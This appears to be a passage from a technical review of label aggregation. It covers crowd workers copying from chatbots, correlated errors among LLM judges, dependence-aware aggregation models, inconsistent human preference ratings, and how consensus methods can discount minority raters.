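Many crowd workers can now copy from a common source, a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey respondents, said they used language models for open-ended questions. Organisers can reduce this, but not end it, by disabling copying and pasting or showing the question as an image. Some organisers supply the common source themselves by showing workers a model's suggested label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tried this on a deliberately ambiguous task and found that the suggestions influenced the workers' own labels.

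An organiser could also put each question to a chatbot and check how much two raters still agree after accounting for its answer. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) measured this remaining agreement on subjective labelling tasks. When the organiser consulted the same chatbot that supplied a rater's answers, the agreement was consistently weaker between that chatbot and a person than between two people. But two answers from the same chatbot could remain dependent even after accounting for a third. The check should therefore detect a lone chatbot user among people, though a large group of chatbot users could still make each other look reliable.

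### Language models as judges

Developers also use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. To measure how much such judges overlap, researchers compare them with a set of reference answers and calculate the correlation between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent judges. The panel is therefore worth

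n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However many judges join, this number stays below 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

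Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on this task and three others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the results for simulated judges with the same error rates whose errors are independent.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best single judge | If judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
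| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Estimating the judges' reliability improved on counting votes by at most 0.8 points. The best single judge did better on three tasks, but identifying that judge would require an answer key.

Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so a model could count as wrong for giving an answer that 40 of the 100 people gave. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

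Two other research groups used the same formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with leading commercial ones on pairs of responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models on MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
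| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The number of independent votes does not predict accuracy well. The three commercial models count as the fewest independent votes, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs. A mixed panel of 11 commercial and open models counts as 3.8 votes and was right on 91.5%. By the same formula, the five raters in the copying example count as 2.3 votes, but their majority is right only 60% of the time.

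Part of the high correlation among the best judges could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges err independently on 4% of pairs, and the key is wrong on 4% of pairs. Each judge would then match the key about 92% of the time, as the three commercial models did on average. Their measured error correlation would be 0.46, even though their actual errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference labels at random hardly affected the result for the ten open judges. But those judges err on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels matter much less for them.

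Choosing judges from different companies only partly reduces shared mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

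Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another, using samples of 100 items from one category of questions. The preference was significant in 79% of samples when they treated each of a sample's 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in 52% when they treated each item as one observation.

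### Modelling the dependence

If judges depend on each other, a model can include that dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. With xⱼ = 1 if judge j says "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ hⱼxⱼ + Σ over pairs Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ ).

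A high hⱼ means that judge j says "yes" readily, and a positive Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k tend to say "yes" together. The values of h depend on the true answer, but if W does not, the pair terms cancel in the odds and the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between judges.

If W also depends on the true answer, the level of agreement between judges is itself evidence about that answer. In an extreme case, every judge says "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, but the judges mostly vote alike when the truth is "yes" and split more evenly when it is "no". Each judge alone is a spammer by Raykar and Yu's definition, but with enough judges, the size of the majority reveals the true answer almost perfectly, whichever way the majority votes.

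Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an example in which assuming that three judges vote independently reverses the verdict. The first and third judges usually vote alike, and the second usually differs from them. On one item, the first votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". Multiplying the judges' individual probabilities, which are all correct, gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. The true probability is 0.04, which accounts for how unusual this combination of votes is. But the combination occurs on only about one item in 400, and over all items the independence rule is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the correct rule.

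The gains were larger in tests with six language models as judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues used EM to fit both kinds of model without true labels. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, the full pair model raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on whether a text was relevant to a question, from 72% to 79% on whether a comment was toxic, and from 61% to 68% on whether a summary was correct. With six judges, the full pair model requires estimating 42 numbers instead of 12, and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

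*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. It splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into S − L. An entry in this inverse is zero if two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are fixed. S is mostly zeros and represents direct links between particular judges. L has low rank, meaning a few patterns account for all its entries, and represents the hidden influences, one of which should be the quality of the response.

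CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD treats the leading eigenvector of L as quality and weights the judges accordingly. CARE-Tensor uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then uses how the three groups' scores vary together to estimate how judges score good and bad responses, with and without the unwanted influence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for panels of 11 to 20 small language models.

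| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better answer (PKU) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer answer (PKU) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Forum answers (SHP) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat both older methods on every task. Dawid and Skene's method scored 15 points below majority voting on the two PKU tasks, a much larger loss than any Kohli found. CARE-SVD, which is better suited to numerical scores, fell below majority voting on three tasks.

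By default, CARE treats the hidden influence that the judges share most strongly as quality. In the copying example, that would be the copied source, unless S accounted for the copies' agreement as direct links. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of items rated by people. A small answer key does not always lead to a more sophisticated rule, though. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human labels per dataset to choose between majority voting and three alternatives on eight new datasets, and their procedure chose majority voting every time.

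### A minority that looks like noise

Now suppose that nobody copies or makes mistakes, but seven of ten raters share one view and three share another. Each rater always reports their own view, and the two views differ on half of the questions. The majority vote always matches the view of the seven, so EM gives them an accuracy of 1. The other three match the majority half the time, so EM gives them an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero.

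Three people who tossed coins would get the same weight as the three members of the minority. But the minority members agree with each other on every question, while any two coin-tossers agree on only about half. The reliability score cannot show this difference because it compares each rater only with the estimated truth. If the two views differed on 70% of questions, the minority would get an accuracy of 0.3, and a weighted vote would count each of their answers as a vote for the opposite answer.

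People who rate language models often disagree for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences*, the study that released the individual answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, traced disagreements to four broad causes: underspecified requests, tastes in style, refusals to answer, and rating errors. Most came from causes such as the first two. If someone asks for travel advice without giving a budget, one rater may prefer a response about hostels and another a response about hotels. A confusion matrix would count one of them as mistaken, and RGPO would often discard such a pair as a tie.

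Some disagreement comes from the item rather than the rater. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave texts from published coding tasks to 165 crowd workers. Two workers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on texts that had divided an earlier group of people than on texts with unanimous labels.

### Answers that change

A rater may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a request is.

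In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs differed by at least that much, although some of those requests were not equally harmful. Among pairs that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

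Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the request and response were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of the content, including their assumption that nobody has a firm opinion about a greeting.

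The instability also affected the final labels. In PluriHarms, leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as unstable answers being biased towards leniency, but the scale may explain part of it. Someone who rates almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency would favour such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

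### What three checks can separate

In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use to test whether a group shares one set of answers. The theory also estimates what those answers are and how well each member knows them. It assumes that each person either knows the group's answer or guesses, and it defines competence as the share of answers known. On yes-or-no questions, competence equals the edge over guessing, so the corrected agreement between two people is again the product of their competences.

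If there is only one set of answers, the table of corrected agreements has one large eigenvalue and the rest are close to zero. Researchers usually require the largest eigenvalue to be at least three times the second largest, and all competences to be positive. More recent work suggests the ratio should be considerably higher, perhaps five.

In the example with seven raters against three, the eigenvalues are 7 and 3, so the ratio is 2.3 and the group fails the test. The copying example also fails, with eigenvalues of about 3.1 and 1.2. But eight raters against two would give a ratio of 4, which passes the usual threshold, so the test can miss a small minority. It can also miss a larger minority if the questions don't reveal the difference, as happened with the teachers who wanted the robot to jump. If every rater shares the same misconception, the group passes the test perfectly.

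Repeating some questions to the same person separates stable answers from random ones. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives the same yes-or-no answer twice only half the time. A member of the minority who reports the group's view correctly 90% of the time repeats an answer 82% of the time. The repeats have to be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. But people will also pass this test if they always answer "yes", repeat a mistake, or consult the same chatbot again. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person can be perfectly consistent while taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "kind".

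Mixture models look for the groups directly. Dawid and Skene sort items into hidden classes, while a mixture model sorts raters into hidden groups, each with its own answers or scores. If group g makes up a share w_g of the raters, the probability of everything that one rater answered is

Σ_g w_g Πₙ P_g(yₙ),

where P_g(yₙ) is the probability that a member of group g gives answer yₙ to question n. EM alternates between estimating each rater's group and re-estimating each group's answers. Suppose two equally large groups hold opposite views on some questions, and members report their group's view 90% of the time. One answer to such a question gives odds of 9 to 1 about which group the rater belongs to, and four answers that all point the same way give 6,561 to 1.

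This depends on knowing which answers came from the same person. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A model that assumed all the comparisons came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

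If half of the raters prefer iced coffee to lukewarm and lukewarm to hot, and the other half have the reverse order, every pair splits evenly. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three coffees the same score, as it would if everyone chose at random. With many temperatures and less extreme preferences, the pattern of splits contains more information, and Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without rater identifiers. The same approach failed with a language model and two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. When the researchers trained the model as if there were a single rater, it wrote many medium-length sentences.

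The table summarises the results to expect from each check on yes-or-no questions, assuming that the organiser knows who gave each answer.

| Source of the answers | A second large eigenvalue | Same answer when asked again | A separate group in a mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing | No | Half the time | No |
| A minority's stable opinion | Yes, if the group is large enough | Usually | Yes |
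| Several raters copying one source | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A misconception that some raters share | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A misconception that all raters share | No | Usually | No |

These checks can show that a minority is not answering at random, but they cannot show whether it is wrong, because the three middle rows are the same. Finding that out requires information from outside the votes. Questions with known answers can reveal a misconception, and comparing raters' answers with a chatbot's can suggest copying. For questions of taste, the organiser can ask people for their reasons.

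### Is a consensus worth estimating?

Researchers use cultural consensus theory to learn what a community believes, so they treat the shared belief as the correct answer, whether or not it is true. Giving more weight to people who know the culture well lets them work with small samples. Even if average competence is only 0.5, 29 people are enough to classify 95% of the questions correctly with high confidence. The theory requires researchers to check that the community shares a single set of answers before they estimate it.

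Coyne explains when a similar defence applies to people who rate language models, by distinguishing three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the second, they provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. In the third, they have authority because they form a representative group, and their decisions count because of whom they represent. Agreement between raters is a sensible check on extension and on evidence about facts, but not when raters report a community's range of opinion or decide on its behalf. To describe community standards, Coyne recommends recording the share of raters who chose each answer instead of only the most common answer.

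The objection to consensus estimates is that they let the majority decide who is competent. The three dissenting raters in the example above get a weight of zero only because seven people disagree with them. If the numbers were reversed, the other group would seem to be guessing. Weighting by reliability can also discount a minority more completely than a simple vote does. Suppose the seven sometimes make mistakes and split four to three on a question, and the dissenters agree with the smaller group. A simple vote would favour that group's answer six to four, but the weighted vote ignores the dissenters, so the larger group's answer wins.

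When raters serve as an authority, giving them less weight because they disagree with the majority amounts to taking away their votes. Coyne argues that if a majority and a minority have very different preferences, a developer who relies on evidence or authority may need to weight answers by group. Reliability scores cannot be used for this, because they count belonging to the smaller group as a lack of skill.

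The defence is therefore sound if the organiser wants to know what most people in the group think and says so, but not if the organiser presents the scores as measures of accuracy and uses them to choose who rates next. Once the organiser drops the three dissenters, the remaining seven agree on everything and the eigenvalue test passes.
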